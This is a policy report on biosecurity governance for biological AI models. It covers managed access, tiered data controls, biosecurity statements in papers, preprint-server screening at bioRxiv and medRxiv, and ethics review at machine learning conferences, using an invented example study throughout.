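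Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, also want hosts to focus on who the user is. They argue that filtering requests and outputs works badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. They propose three tiers of user checks, inspired by the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering.

These checks can exclude people who should have access, because a small or new institution, particularly in a poorer country, may find it harder to prove that it is legitimate. Smith and Sandbrink warn that access controls might obstruct research without effectively preventing misuse, and note that scientists have criticized a US database of human genetic data for being needlessly difficult to use. CEPI plans to set clear, objective criteria in advance for its AI system, so that responsible users anywhere in the world can get access.

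A managed release also requires money for computers, legal work and staff to check users. National laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they could manage this, but smaller organizations found the cost difficult. Academics have little incentive to try. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), whose author sits on academic promotion committees, points out that these committees only recently began to value open-source software and that most would not give similar credit for a managed release.

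Journals can make it harder to restrict access to a model. One US national laboratory had a detailed model of how epidemics spread that only federal agencies could use. It found very few journals that would publish results without open access to the model. A participant in NTI's project suggested that journals could create or support managed access platforms. This would let them still require sharing while allowing exceptions to full openness.

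Managed access may also become less effective as general AI systems improve. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that these systems may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools from public material.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

Restricting a finished model does little if anyone can train another one on the same data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes controls on the data, sorting it into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it. Some of the same researchers also described the proposal in *Science* in February 2026.

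| Level | What it covers | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | Data that teach a model the general patterns of viruses infecting animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, for viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use, within a secure research environment |
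| BDL-4 | Data on variants with more dangerous traits than known natural viruses, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, within a secure environment with closer monitoring |

In a secure research environment, approved scientists bring their code to the data and can take out only results that have passed a check. Health researchers already work this way with patient records. A scientist who trained a model on the most hazardous data could not take the weights out, so the level of the data could determine in advance how the group may release its model.

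Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write rules for pathogen data and examine the most worrying experiments. The lead researcher would classify a dataset before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. Researchers could appeal to a separate body. The rules would apply to all scientists, including privately funded ones. If Congress is slow to act, NIH could start with its own rules.

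The proposal covers only newly created data. It would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing matters most. The levels assume that measurements of what a virus does are more useful for dangerous capabilities than its sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption still needs testing, and some existing models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If such models keep improving, BDL-1 data may need stricter controls.

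In August 2026, RAND also recommended safeguards for both biological tools and datasets, as part of nine measures against AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

### Leaving viral data out of training

Developers can also limit what a model learns and then release it openly. Evo 2's developers excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. EvolutionaryScale, the company behind the protein model ESM3, left certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of the training data for the version whose weights it released. The company combines this approach with API access to ESM3 itself.

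Bloomfield and colleagues report that leaving out viral data made both models noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses. The developers intended this, but it also makes the models less useful to vaccine designers. Early evidence suggests that the safeguard does not last once the weights are public, because further training can restore some of the missing ability.

### How many models are open or have safeguards

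The largest recent count is Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in February 2026. It covers 1,196 models released since about September 2024, including some general-purpose language models.

| What developers released or reported | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Code for running the model | 58% |
| Training data | 46% |
| Code for training the model | 28% |
| Weights | 23% |
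| Access only through an API | 3.8% |
| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% |
| A documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |

Epoch AI does not report what share of models are open in every respect, but it can be at most 23%, the share with public weights. More than half of the models with safeguards are leading general-purpose language models, and only 1.4% of the other models have any safeguards.

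These figures are somewhat uncertain because Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the information from papers, although its staff checked every reported safeguard by hand. Some developers may also have considered misuse without writing about it. Epoch AI uses managed access for the safeguard details, which it removed from its public database and shares on request with people who have a legitimate interest.

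Most biological models may not need a safeguard, so the overall percentage exaggerates the problem, and the riskiest tools are a better guide. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarizes an assessment of 57 leading tools, which rated 13 red (high concern) and 15 amber (needing case-by-case assessment). Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source, so developers of the most worrying tools are not reliably more cautious about release than other developers.

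### What the example group could release

The group behind the example study can safely publish most of its paper, including the general method and the accuracy of the predictions. The group could show that the model works by publishing results for variants already in circulation, and leave out any ranking of variants nobody has seen. Readers would lose some evidence that the model can make accurate predictions about future variants, but peer reviewers could examine the withheld ranking confidentially.

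Whether to release the weights is harder to decide. Under NTI's framework, the model probably belongs at level 3. It covers one virus and uses existing measurements, but it predicts a trait that matters for immune evasion. The group could offer an API to identifiable, legitimate users and give the full model only to those who need it. If the model later turned out to work for related viruses, level 4 might be more appropriate.

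Managed access to the model offers less protection if the other laboratories' measurements are already public, because a capable outsider could use them with the group's code to train a similar model. Withholding the group's cleaned and merged table, or its training code, would only slow that work down. Managed access might still be worthwhile because it would stop people who could run a finished model but not build one. The group would have to weigh that benefit against years of checking users and paying for a server.

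Bloomfield and colleagues' rules would not apply to the existing measurements. If the group's partners produced a new dataset of the same kind for a virus from a family with pandemic potential, it could fall under BDL-4, which lists antibody binding as an example. The restrictions would be lifted during a major outbreak of that virus.

The group should ask the journal early whether it will accept managed access, and offer reviewers the code and weights from the start to avoid a dispute like the one over AlphaFold 3. It also has to decide what to do with the weights before it posts a preprint.

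## Writing the biosecurity statement in a biological AI paper

Authors can explain a release decision in a biosecurity statement, a passage in the paper that describes the misuse risks and how the authors addressed them. It may be a paragraph in the discussion or a separate section near the end. Critics of the AlphaFold 3 paper had to guess at the reasons for its release decision, and a good statement saves editors, reviewers and other developers from having to do the same.

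### What a useful statement contains

Biosecurity statements have no widely accepted format. *The Biorisk Management Casebook* (Greene, Brink and colleagues, 2023) suggests that organizations record a project's risks, how they assessed them, what they did to reduce them and who was responsible. For a biological AI model, readers also need to know what the authors held back and what risk remains. The vague entries in the table are invented.

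| Part | A useful entry | A vague entry |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable misuse | A plain sentence on what kind of harm the model could assist | "Like any technology, our model could be misused" |
| Consultation | The advisers' fields, their independence and what they saw | "We consulted experts" |
| Tests | The question, the comparison and the result | "We evaluated the model for safety" |
| Withheld or filtered material | Each part, the reason, and how to apply for access | "Some data are available on request" |
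| Remaining risk | What the safeguards would not prevent | "Risks are minimal" |
| Contact | An address that somebody will still read in five years | The email address of a departing student |

The statement can describe misuse in general terms. Carter and Butchello, for example, write that some tools for guiding vaccine development could also help someone design harmful variants. Readers can see from this why the authors were cautious without learning how to design such a variant.

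Authors should describe their tests in more detail. They should say whether they compared the model with public tools, because a model that adds nothing to those tools probably adds little risk. They should also say what they did not test.

Many authors could truthfully write that their model poses little risk, but unless they give a reason, readers can't tell how carefully they considered the question. The reason can be brief. For example, a group whose model predicts how well industrial enzymes tolerate heat could say so and add that it trained the model on no pathogen data.

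### The 2024 commitments on protein design

Many protein designers have already promised to disclose risks. The promise grew out of a summit that the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held in October 2023, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. Science publishers and White House officials took part, according to the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*.

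*Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024) contains ten voluntary commitments and had 186 signatories by April 2025. Signatories agree to keep evaluating their software, to seek out and reduce meaningful risks, and to communicate the benefits and risks of their research. One suggested way to communicate these is to disclose them, along with safeguards, when publishing new software. If a meaningful risk remains, developers should limit access and inform "appropriate audiences", which need not include the public, but they should never overstate a risk to justify secrecy.

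This gives authors a good reason to write a statement, but the disclosure is only a suggestion. Each signatory decides how to carry out the commitments, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. UW Medicine notes that signatories do not speak for their institutions. A commentary in *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research* said the commitments contained many principles but relatively few concrete actions. A workshop in January 2025 tried to build on them, and its report, *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, recommends actions for scientists, policy specialists and funders.

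### What readers can check in published statements

Developers' public statements differ greatly in how much a reader can verify. Google DeepMind reported consulting experts on AlphaFold 3, and Evo 2's developers reported excluding certain viruses from its training data. Generate Biomedicines, a protein design company, describes its contacts with policymakers and academics in *Responsible Use of AI* (2026), and says that several senior staff signed the 2024 commitments as individuals.

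The fourth example is *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, in which Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for dual-use content in preprints. In their impact statement, a passage on social consequences that is common in machine learning papers, they warned that others could misuse their screening tool for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research.

| Statement | What a reader could check | What remains unclear |
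|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Very little, since the passage on consultation names no experts | What the experts saw, and whether any of them objected |
| Evo 2 | Whether the released model does badly on the excluded viruses | How much ability further training could restore |
| Generate Biomedicines | The list of signatories, where three people give the company as an affiliation | What tests, if any, lie behind a particular model |
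| Sharma and colleagues | The code, the scoring rules and the published prompts | Who will take part in the promised "multi-stakeholder governance" |

The claim about Evo 2 is the easiest to test because it concerns the model itself, and the model's weak results on viral tasks support it. The AlphaFold 3 and Generate Biomedicines passages mostly describe how the developers behaved, so readers have to trust their account. Even small additions, such as the advisers' names or a summary of their recommendations, would help.

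Sharma and colleagues are specific about two kinds of misuse, which is better than a general disclaimer. But their impact statement does not discuss whether the results could help someone cause biological harm, an obvious question for a study of hazardous information.

Authors who want more examples can consult a collection that biosecurity researchers Langenkamp and Alexanian proposed in 2025. In *Five Tractable Biosecurity Projects You Could Start Tomorrow*, they argued that developers of biological design tools often care about misuse but do not know what to do. They hoped a set of existing statements would provide templates and lead to shared norms.

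Shiying. H and ptnhean (2025) announced a first draft of their *Biosecurity Statements Repository* in October, with roughly 10 to 20 examples. One sheet shows which of eight kinds of action each developer took, and another gives the original wording. For AlphaFold 3, the compilers recorded an acknowledgment of dual-use risk, work with experts, an evaluation and community consultations. They did not list the separate category for publishing an evaluation's tests or results.

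The compilers chose their examples, so the collection cannot show how common biosecurity statements are. Epoch AI's count is more helpful for that, and few recent models in it had a documented safeguard or risk assessment. The share of papers with some kind of statement could be higher, because a sentence that only asserts low risk would presumably count as neither.

### The MDAR checklist

Journals have tried to collect information about dual-use review in a standard form. In late 2017, a group that included editors from *Science*, *Nature*'s publisher and Cell Press began work on Materials Design Analysis Reporting (MDAR), a set of minimum reporting standards for the life sciences intended mainly to make studies easier to replicate. *The MDAR (Materials Design Analysis Reporting) Framework for transparent reporting* (Macleod, Collings and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which 13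 journals and publishing platforms applied a 42-item checklist to 289 manuscripts. Journal staff needed 24 minutes per manuscript on average, and 80% of the 211 authors who responded found the checklist at least somewhat helpful.

The *Materials Design Analysis Reporting (MDAR) Checklist for Authors* has one item on dual-use research of concern (DURC). If a study is subject to DURC rules, the authors name the authority that approved it and give a reference number. In one completed copy, for a study that involved animals and microbes, the authors answered "n/a". That may well have been correct, but a reader can't tell whether anyone considered the risks.

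Greene and colleagues criticize the free-text box that authors filled in during the pilot, because it had too little structure to capture how anyone had assessed or managed a risk. The journals also left the reporting to authors at publication, with little guidance on what to include. Greene and colleagues therefore think the pilot may have tested too early whether such reporting is worthwhile. They want a structured form that funders, institutions and journals could share, so that the record covers a project from its start. Sharma and colleagues repeat the criticism and suggest that preprint servers let authors declare relevant content with structured checkboxes.

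The question also suits computational work poorly because authors report an approval, which a study done entirely on computers usually doesn't need. The group behind the example study could truthfully answer "n/a" and say nothing about its model. The wording is also outdated, since US federal policy no longer uses the term DURC.

### The Dual-Use Quickscan

Greene and colleagues suggest the Dual-Use Quickscan, among other tools, as a model. It is a free online questionnaire from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office. Researchers answer 15 questions with yes, no or unknown (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021, *Dual-Use Quickscan*). Each question comes with an explanation and examples from the literature.

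Eleven questions concern the biological agent, such as whether the research could widen the agent's host range or make it more resistant to treatment. One concerns whether others could use the resulting knowledge or technology maliciously. The last three cover possible harm to the environment, the economy and society. The answers stay on the researcher's computer, and the researcher can save them as a PDF.

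A researcher who answers "yes" or "unknown" to any question should talk to the institution's biosafety adviser. If every answer is "no", dual-use potential is unlikely, though Vennis and colleagues say researchers still cannot rule it out. They recommend completing the questionnaire when applying for a grant, after an important change or an unexpected result, and before publication.

The Biosecurity Office designed the Quickscan for people who work with microorganisms or with knowledge about them. The group in the example study does not modify any virus, so it would probably answer "no" to most questions and "yes" or "unknown" to the one about knowledge and technology. Vennis and colleagues treat more "yes" answers as a sign of greater dual-use potential. Counting answers this way would understate a model's risk, because most of that risk falls under one question. The group should ignore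 the total and discuss its answer to that question with an adviser.

The completed questionnaire is a useful starting point for a biosecurity statement. The authors could report when they filled it in and whom they spoke to afterwards. They would still have to test the model and decide what to release.

### Objections to biosecurity statements

Critics can fairly object that authors are judging their own work. In *Unmet Expectations*, a study of life scientists' views, most participants said their work had little potential for harm. Yet most thought less than once a year about the risks of releasing information, and had received no formal instruction on the subject. They said career pressures discouraged them from considering such risks.

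*AI and biosecurity* (2024) concludes that voluntary assessment of new biological models will not be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers lack biosecurity expertise, and there is no standard way to evaluate the risks. Some of its authors had signed the protein design commitments as supporters.

A biosecurity statement is useful when the authors have noticed the risk, because they know the model best and reviewers and editors can follow up on what they write. A reviewer can ask for a better test than the one described, and an editor can contact a named adviser. But if neither the authors nor the reviewers have noticed a risk, it will be missing from the statement, so a statement cannot replace an independent assessment.

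The biosecurity statement also comes late in a project. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* summarizes a workshop that examined gaps in determining who is responsible for reducing which risks. Many participants stressed oversight and risk assessment before publication. Authors who keep notes on these questions from the funding stage will find the statement much easier to write and will be more likely to make it accurate.

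Statements may also become boilerplate, which is probably their most likely failure. Once a journal requires a paragraph, busy authors will copy one that an editor has already accepted, and a collection of templates makes this easier. Journals can reduce the problem by requiring facts that differ from paper to paper, such as the result of a test or the reason for withholding a file.

They can also require less from most authors. In the MDAR trial, only 15 of the 42 items were relevant to more than half of the manuscripts, and participants commonly suggested a nested checklist that would let users skip whole sections. A biosecurity form could likewise require one sentence and a reason from most authors, and the full set of answers only from those whose models raise a concern.

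The third objection is that naming a risk may advertise it. Often the paper's title already makes the risk plain. Readers can infer that a model of antibody binding might be relevant to immune escape, so a general sentence saying so reveals little. Authors should be more careful with test results. Under the 2024 commitments, safety evaluations must not become "roadmaps for misuse", so authors can publish the conclusion and show the details to reviewers in confidence.

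The objection is much stronger when the misuse isn't obvious. In that case the authors should leave the misuse out of the paper and privately tell the editor and anyone who could fix the problem. They have few established procedures to follow. Langenkamp and Alexanian point out that developers have no standard process for disclosing that a new tool could circumvent DNA screening. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from RAND's Meselson Center, offers a toolkit for such decisions because institutions lack clear guidance.

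### A statement for the example study

The group behind the example study could write the following. All the details are invented.

> Our model predicts how changes in a viral surface protein affect antibody binding. We built it for vaccine design, but someone could also use it to look for variants that escape existing antibodies. Our university's biosafety committee reviewed the release plan. Two independent advisers, a virologist and a machine learning security specialist, had full access to the model and advised us not to publish the weights. The model did no better than a simple comparison method on two related viruses absent from the training data, and we have not tested it on other viruses. We are publishing the method, the accuracy results and predictions for variants already in circulation. We are withholding the weights, the training code and our ranking of variants that nobody has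 yet observed. The journal's reviewers examined all three withheld items. Researchers with a suitable affiliation can use the model online, and those who need the weights can apply for them. These limits would not stop a skilled group from training a similar model on published measurements. We will review them in twelve months, or sooner if we find the model works for other viruses. Readers can report concerns to the university's biosafety office.

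A reader could ask the committee whether it reviewed the plan, or try the model online and compare its accuracy with the published figures. The authors should keep the sentence about a similar model, even though it makes their safeguards look weaker, because an editor needs to know how much protection the restrictions offer before agreeing to them.

The group should include the statement in both the preprint and the journal article, and repeat it on the page where researchers apply for the weights, because some applicants will never open the paper.

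## How bioRxiv and medRxiv screen preprints

A preprint server is often the first outside organization to receive a finished paper, along with any biosecurity statement in it. bioRxiv, which opened in 2013, and medRxiv, which opened in 2019 for clinical research, are two of the most popular in the life sciences. openRxiv, a nonprofit launched in 2025, runs both. Richard Sever estimates in *The Story behind the Science* (2026) that only about 12% of biologists post preprints, so many papers never go through a preprint server's screening. Sever co-founded both servers and works for openRxiv, and much of what is publicly known about how the servers handle dual-use research comes from him.

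Neither server carries out peer review. Screeners decide whether a paper is suitable for posting, not whether its findings are correct or important.

### Staff, software and volunteers

bioRxiv (2022) describes a process that starts with its own staff, who have scientific and editorial expertise. They check that the submission is complete, that it falls within the server's scope and that it is a research article. They turn away reviews, commentaries, opinion pieces and stand-alone laboratory protocols. Authors who want to present software must do so in a research article that contains data, such as examples of the software's output or a new analysis of published results. A group therefore can't use bioRxiv to post a bare announcement of a biological AI model with a link to the files. It has to show what the model does, which gives screeners something to judge.

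Software then compares the text with material already online to find plagiarism and duplicate papers. bioRxiv does not mention any automated check for dangerous content.

Next, the paper goes to an Affiliate, a volunteer scientist who leads a research group. Affiliates mainly consider whether the paper presents biological research and whether posting it could harm the public. If an Affiliate has concerns, the staff discuss the paper further.

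The question about harm is broad enough that it could cover a model or a designed protein, since an Affiliate can raise a concern without finding a virus or an experiment on a list. But the answer depends on which risks the Affiliate recognizes. bioRxiv's example of a harmful paper is one that disputes the link between tobacco and cancer. An Affiliate guided by that example would look for alarming claims that may be false, but dual-use research is usually most dangerous when its findings are correct.

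Staff can escalate a paper at any stage and may consult the server's founders, other Affiliates or outside advisers. They may then decline the paper or return it to the authors to address the concerns. bioRxiv does not say how often it consults outside advisers or whether any of them specialize in biosecurity.

Screening usually takes 24 to 48 hours, though weekends, holidays and internal discussions can make it longer. In October 2025, bioRxiv & medRxiv (2025) still said on social media that it took about 48 hours. That is long enough for a volunteer to read a paper and notice an obvious problem, but not to test a model or find a specialist who can.

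### The 5% that bioRxiv turns away

About 5% of submissions do not meet bioRxiv's criteria for posting. This figure covers every reason for rejection, including plagiarism, the wrong type of article and a subject outside biology. bioRxiv gives no breakdown, so misuse risk could account for a few of these papers or none. The figure also excludes papers that authors changed at bioRxiv's request and then posted.

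The 5% figure may also be out of date. In August 2025, Sever said the two servers together turned away more than ten manuscripts a day that seemed formulaic and might have been written by AI, according to infoDOCKET's *AI content is tainting preprints* (2025). Sever's earlier presentation, *Responsible Stewardship of Preprints*, put submissions to both servers at about 4,000 a month. At that volume, ten a day would be more than 7% of all submissions. Submissions have grown since, so the true share is probably lower, but the overall refusal rate could now be well above 5% even if the servers treat dual-use research the same way as before.

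### "Better after peer review"

bioRxiv and medRxiv decline some legitimate research because they think it should be peer reviewed before the public sees it. Staff call this category "better after peer review", or BAPR. bioRxiv uses it most often when the findings could harm the public, for example by leading people to stop taking a medicine.

Papers on DURC also fall into this category, as Sever told the NSABB, the US government's biosecurity advisory board, some years before the pandemic. Screeners therefore only have to decide whether a preprint server is the wrong place for a dangerous result, and journal editors then make the harder decision of whether it should ever become public.

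This division of labor is sensible if the journal reviews papers for dual-use risk, since editors have more time and can consult specialists. It works less well at the many journals that have no such procedure. Peer reviewers may also spend months checking whether a paper is correct without considering whether others could misuse it. Neither server describes a step for passing its concerns to the journal, so the editor may not know about them.

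A paper that medRxiv declines because it should be peer reviewed first is unlikely to be posted there later, since medRxiv accepts manuscripts only until a journal has accepted them.

Authors can also submit a rejected preprint to another server. Smith and Sandbrink found a paper that bioRxiv had turned down over public health concerns and that later appeared on arXiv, a server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. They suggested that servers coordinate their decisions. Sever acknowledged in his presentation that "everything can get published somewhere". His recommendations to the government were mostly about earlier stages: educating researchers, and having funders and institutions oversee the work.

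### Doubtful papers during the pandemic

Before 2020, medRxiv declined work on pathogens with pandemic potential. At its launch, one of its founders said it would "almost certainly not post" studies of pathogens that could cause harm. Such a strict rule made little sense for SARS-CoV-2, which was already widespread. Smith and Sandbrink report that medRxiv began to accept research on the virus because scientists needed to learn about new variants quickly.

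According to Sever, Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, was the first to ask what should count as a pathogen of pandemic potential when the pathogen was already causing a pandemic. Many laboratories had switched to studying the new virus, and one of them might do unacceptably risky research by accident or out of ignorance. The servers arranged a call with Vinson, her colleagues and outside experts, including the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch. Casadevall and Lipsitch agreed to advise on any paper the staff were unsure about, and the virologist Michael Imperiale joined them later.

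Sever says there were "few issues" in the end. He adds that the virus was changing more by infecting billions of people than through anything in the antibody papers the servers might receive.

This is encouraging but weak evidence that the screening worked. The servers posted more than 20,000 COVID papers in roughly the first year of the pandemic, and Sever does not say how many of them staff sent to the advisers or what the advisers recommended. There may have been few dangerous papers, or the screeners may have noticed few of them. His account is also a personal recollection of a process he ran, and Casadevall edited the article it appeared in. The advisers were experts on infectious disease, and screening papers on biological AI models would also have required someone who understood machine learning.

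His point about natural evolution applies only to a virus that is already spreading widely, so it would be a poor reason to post similar work on a virus that few people have caught.

During the pandemic, the servers excluded all predictions of COVID treatments based only on computer analysis. They had received a number of suspect papers that used such predictions to claim that alternative medicines would treat COVID, and Sever and his colleagues worried that people would rush to buy drugs that didn't work or that other patients needed. One eminent biologist called them "wimps" for turning the papers away. The rule was meant to keep out unreliable results rather than prevent misuse, but it shows that the servers can quickly restrict a whole class of computational papers when the danger is clear.

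### medRxiv's stricter checks

medRxiv uses the same basic process with more requirements, because doctors and patients may act on what they read there. medRxiv (2022) explains that staff look for approval by an ethics committee, registration of any clinical trial, and details that could identify a patient. The Affiliates are clinicians and other health professionals.

| | bioRxiv | medRxiv |
|---|---|---|
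| Subject | Biological research | Research on human health |
| Extra checks by staff | Photographs and other obvious identifying details | Ethics approval, trial registration, and a wider range of identifying details |
| Volunteers | Scientists who lead research groups | Clinicians and health professionals |
| Usual time | 24 to 48 hours | 2 to 4 days |
| Public wording on misuse | Material that might pose a "health or biosecurity risk" | Names dual-use research of concern |

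The extra checks mostly protect patients and research participants. An ethics committee asks whether participants gave consent and were treated fairly, and it may have no reason to consider how others could misuse the results. medRxiv reasonably does not accept a biosafety committee's decision in place of ethics approval, but it does not ask for a biosafety or biosecurity review as well.

Staff can confirm within a few days that a trial has a registration number, because somebody else has already done the slow work of reviewing and registering it. Servers might similarly require authors to name the body that reviewed the risk of dual-use research. Sever's presentation lists declarations about competing interests, consent, plagiarism, trial registration and ethics approval, but none about misuse. Smith and Sandbrink wanted preprint servers to require the same declaration as repositories.

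### What the policies say about dual-use research and AI

In *Preprinting Microbiology* (2017), the microbiologist Patrick Schloss called on preprint servers to adopt and publish policies on dual-use research of concern (DURC). He described the screening at bioRxiv and a rival server as a basic check for offensive or nonscientific content.

By 2022, both servers had some public wording on misuse risk. bioRxiv told authors that it screened for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk, but Smith and Sandbrink could not find any public explanation of what that meant. They did find several papers on bioRxiv that described ways to engineer viruses, which suggested to them that its standard was fairly permissive. Their investigation was preliminary and relied on public documents, so they could not see what bioRxiv had declined.

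medRxiv is more explicit. In a version of its FAQ written before openRxiv took over, it says that it screens for material that could endanger patients or the public, and that this may include studies describing dual-use research of concern. It does not define the term, which US federal policy has since dropped, or explain how a screener should recognize such a study.

In May 2026, Sharma and colleagues, who scored bioRxiv abstracts with a language model, argued that policies on dual-use research of concern, including bioRxiv's, had not been meaningfully updated since the rise of generative AI. They said this leaves a growing gap for designed proteins and sequences.

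The criticism is fair to the written policy but less convincing about the screening itself, because the Affiliates' question about harm is not limited to known agents. The greater problem is probably that many Affiliates would not recognize a dangerous design, and bioRxiv's published description gives them no examples involving AI.

openRxiv does not appear to have published any rule on biological AI models, linked code or designed sequences. Its public statements on AI have mostly concerned the writing and reviewing of papers. In November 2025, it offered authors an optional AI tool that reviews their manuscript, according to a post on home.social's *#openrxiv* page. Nothing in the post suggests that the tool looks for misuse risk. The medRxiv FAQ tells authors to describe how they used generative AI and holds them responsible for the result.

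*Why preprint servers are increasing moderation* (Open Access Tracking Project, 2026), a summary of a *Nature* article, reports that some preprint servers have recently tightened moderation because of AI-generated manuscripts and junk science. If this brings more staff and better software, servers could more easily add a check for dual-use risks, but screeners focused on finding fake papers may pay less attention to a well-written paper from a respected laboratory.

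### What screeners see of code and weights

Authors can upload supplementary files with a preprint, and medRxiv posts them unchanged. It requires that its screeners be able to open the files easily, so a screener could look at an attached table of measurements or short program.

Code and model weights are more often behind a link, and neither server mentions opening links when describing its screening. A careful Affiliate might open one, but a large repository can take hours to understand, and nobody can judge model weights by looking at them. In most cases the screener probably sees only the authors' description of the files.

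The servers also have no control over a repository on another site. If they decline a paper, its code and weights stay online. Authors can add files to the repository after the preprint has passed screening.

It would help if the submission form asked authors whether they are releasing model weights, where the files are and whether anyone has assessed the risk. An Affiliate could read the answers in a minute and would at least know when a harmless-looking paper came with a powerful tool. Screeners already rely on authors for information about ethics approval and competing interests.

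### Removing a preprint after posting

If screeners miss a problem, the server can still act later, but its normal procedures do not remove information from public view. An author who finds a serious error can withdraw a preprint. medRxiv then adds a notice and a watermark, but readers can still open the original. Earlier versions also remain available after a revision, so if a group deletes a sensitive table from the second version, anyone can still read it in the first.

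Taking a paper down completely is a separate and much rarer step. Sever's presentation lists three grounds for it: copyright infringement, risk to an individual and biosecurity. medRxiv says it has removed papers for legal or safety reasons only in extremely rare cases. It does not say whether any of those cases involved misuse risk, who makes the decision or how an outsider should report a concern.

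Taking a preprint down can limit the damage, particularly if it happens within hours, but copies spread fast. Search engines and scholarly databases index preprints, an outside archive stores them, and medRxiv gives researchers free access to its full collection for analysis by computer. The server can delete only its own copy and ask others to delete theirs.

A takedown may also draw attention to a paper that few people had noticed. The server could reduce this risk by contacting the authors and any site that hosts linked code before removing the paper, and by giving only a brief, neutral reason for the removal.

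### The example study at bioRxiv

The example study would probably go to bioRxiv, because it is about viral proteins rather than patients. Suppose the paper includes the biosecurity statement described earlier and the researchers follow its release plan.

Staff would find a complete research article with data and no plagiarism. An Affiliate would easily answer the question about biological research, but the answer on harm to the public would depend largely on the Affiliate's field. A computational biologist might see a routine prediction model, while a virologist might pause at the sentence about its potential use in looking for variants that escape antibodies.

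If the Affiliate flagged the paper, the staff would discuss it and might ask an outside adviser. They would probably post it, because the group has already withheld the riskiest parts and bioRxiv has posted papers on engineering viruses. If the virus were already common, they could also argue, as Sever did about SARS-CoV-2, that new variants were arising naturally anyway. They would have more reason to hesitate if the virus were rare in people but had pandemic potential.

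However, the group's honesty about misuse could make its paper harder to post. Another group might release its weights without mentioning misuse, and its paper could pass in a day because the Affiliate saw nothing in the text to question. UKRI promises applicants that declaring a risk will not prejudice its funding decisions, but bioRxiv makes no such promise in its description of screening. bioRxiv could reduce the problem by telling authors that a clear statement of risks and safeguards makes a paper easier to post.

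If bioRxiv declined the paper because it thought the work should be peer reviewed before release, the group should tell the journal's editor and explain the server's concern, since bioRxiv might not. If the group's funder requires a preprint, as the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative did in its 2025 program, the group would also have to ask for an exception or look for another server. Posting the unchanged paper on another server would satisfy the funder but defeat the purpose of bioRxiv's decision.

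## Machine learning conferences and arXiv

Many biological AI models first appear outside biology's preprint servers and journals. Their developers often come from machine learning, where researchers usually post a paper on arXiv and submit it to one of three large annual conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) or the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). A better way to train a protein model is a machine learning result as well as a biological one, and ICML invites papers on applications in the biosciences. A conference paper carries about as much prestige in machine learning as a journal article does in biology, so developers may never send their work to a journal, and the conference's reviewers may be the only ones who assess it.

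### Thousands of papers and a fixed calendar

NeurIPS received 21,575 papers for its main track in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). It had 20,518 reviewers and accepted about a quarter of the papers. The program chairs acknowledged that rapid growth had brought in less experienced reviewers, and that some reviewers might not be qualified to judge newer topics such as language models. The problem is probably worse for virology, which few machine learning researchers have studied.

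Conference organizers have little time to find a specialist. Authors submitted papers to ICML by January 28, 2026, and were due to receive decisions on April 30. The NeurIPS chairs wrote that even giving authors an extra chance to respond to new criticisms would take weeks and derail the conference's planning.

Conference reviewers may also see less of a study than journal reviewers would. Neither NeurIPS nor ICLR requires them to read supplementary material, and NeurIPS warns them about submitted code and outside links, which could contain security vulnerabilities. A reviewer can therefore meet the conference's requirements without opening the files that matter most for misuse. Papers are also anonymous during review, so reviewers do not know the authors' institution or whether it takes biosecurity seriously.

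### Ethics review since 2020

NeurIPS piloted ethics reviews in 2020 and required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist. NeurIPS (2021) also announced that program chairs could reject papers on ethical grounds in extreme cases. It adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023.

The NeurIPS organizers intended ethics review to educate researchers more than to filter papers. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) argued for norms that teach researchers about ethical harms and dual uses, rather than penalties. They also decided not to require review by an outside ethics board, because access to such boards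 varies greatly between countries.

### What the three conferences ask now

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authors write | A checklist that covers harms and safeguards | An impact statement, which can be a stock sentence | An optional ethics statement of up to one page |
| Wording closest to biological misuse | Models with "a high risk for misuse or dual-use" | Applications connected to human rights, "e.g., weapons" | "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications" |
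| Who can refuse a paper on ethical grounds | Program chairs | Program chairs | The conference, at any point |
| What becomes public | Accepted papers, and rejected ones if the authors agree | Accepted papers with the version first submitted, and rejected ones if the authors agree | All papers, including rejected and withdrawn ones |

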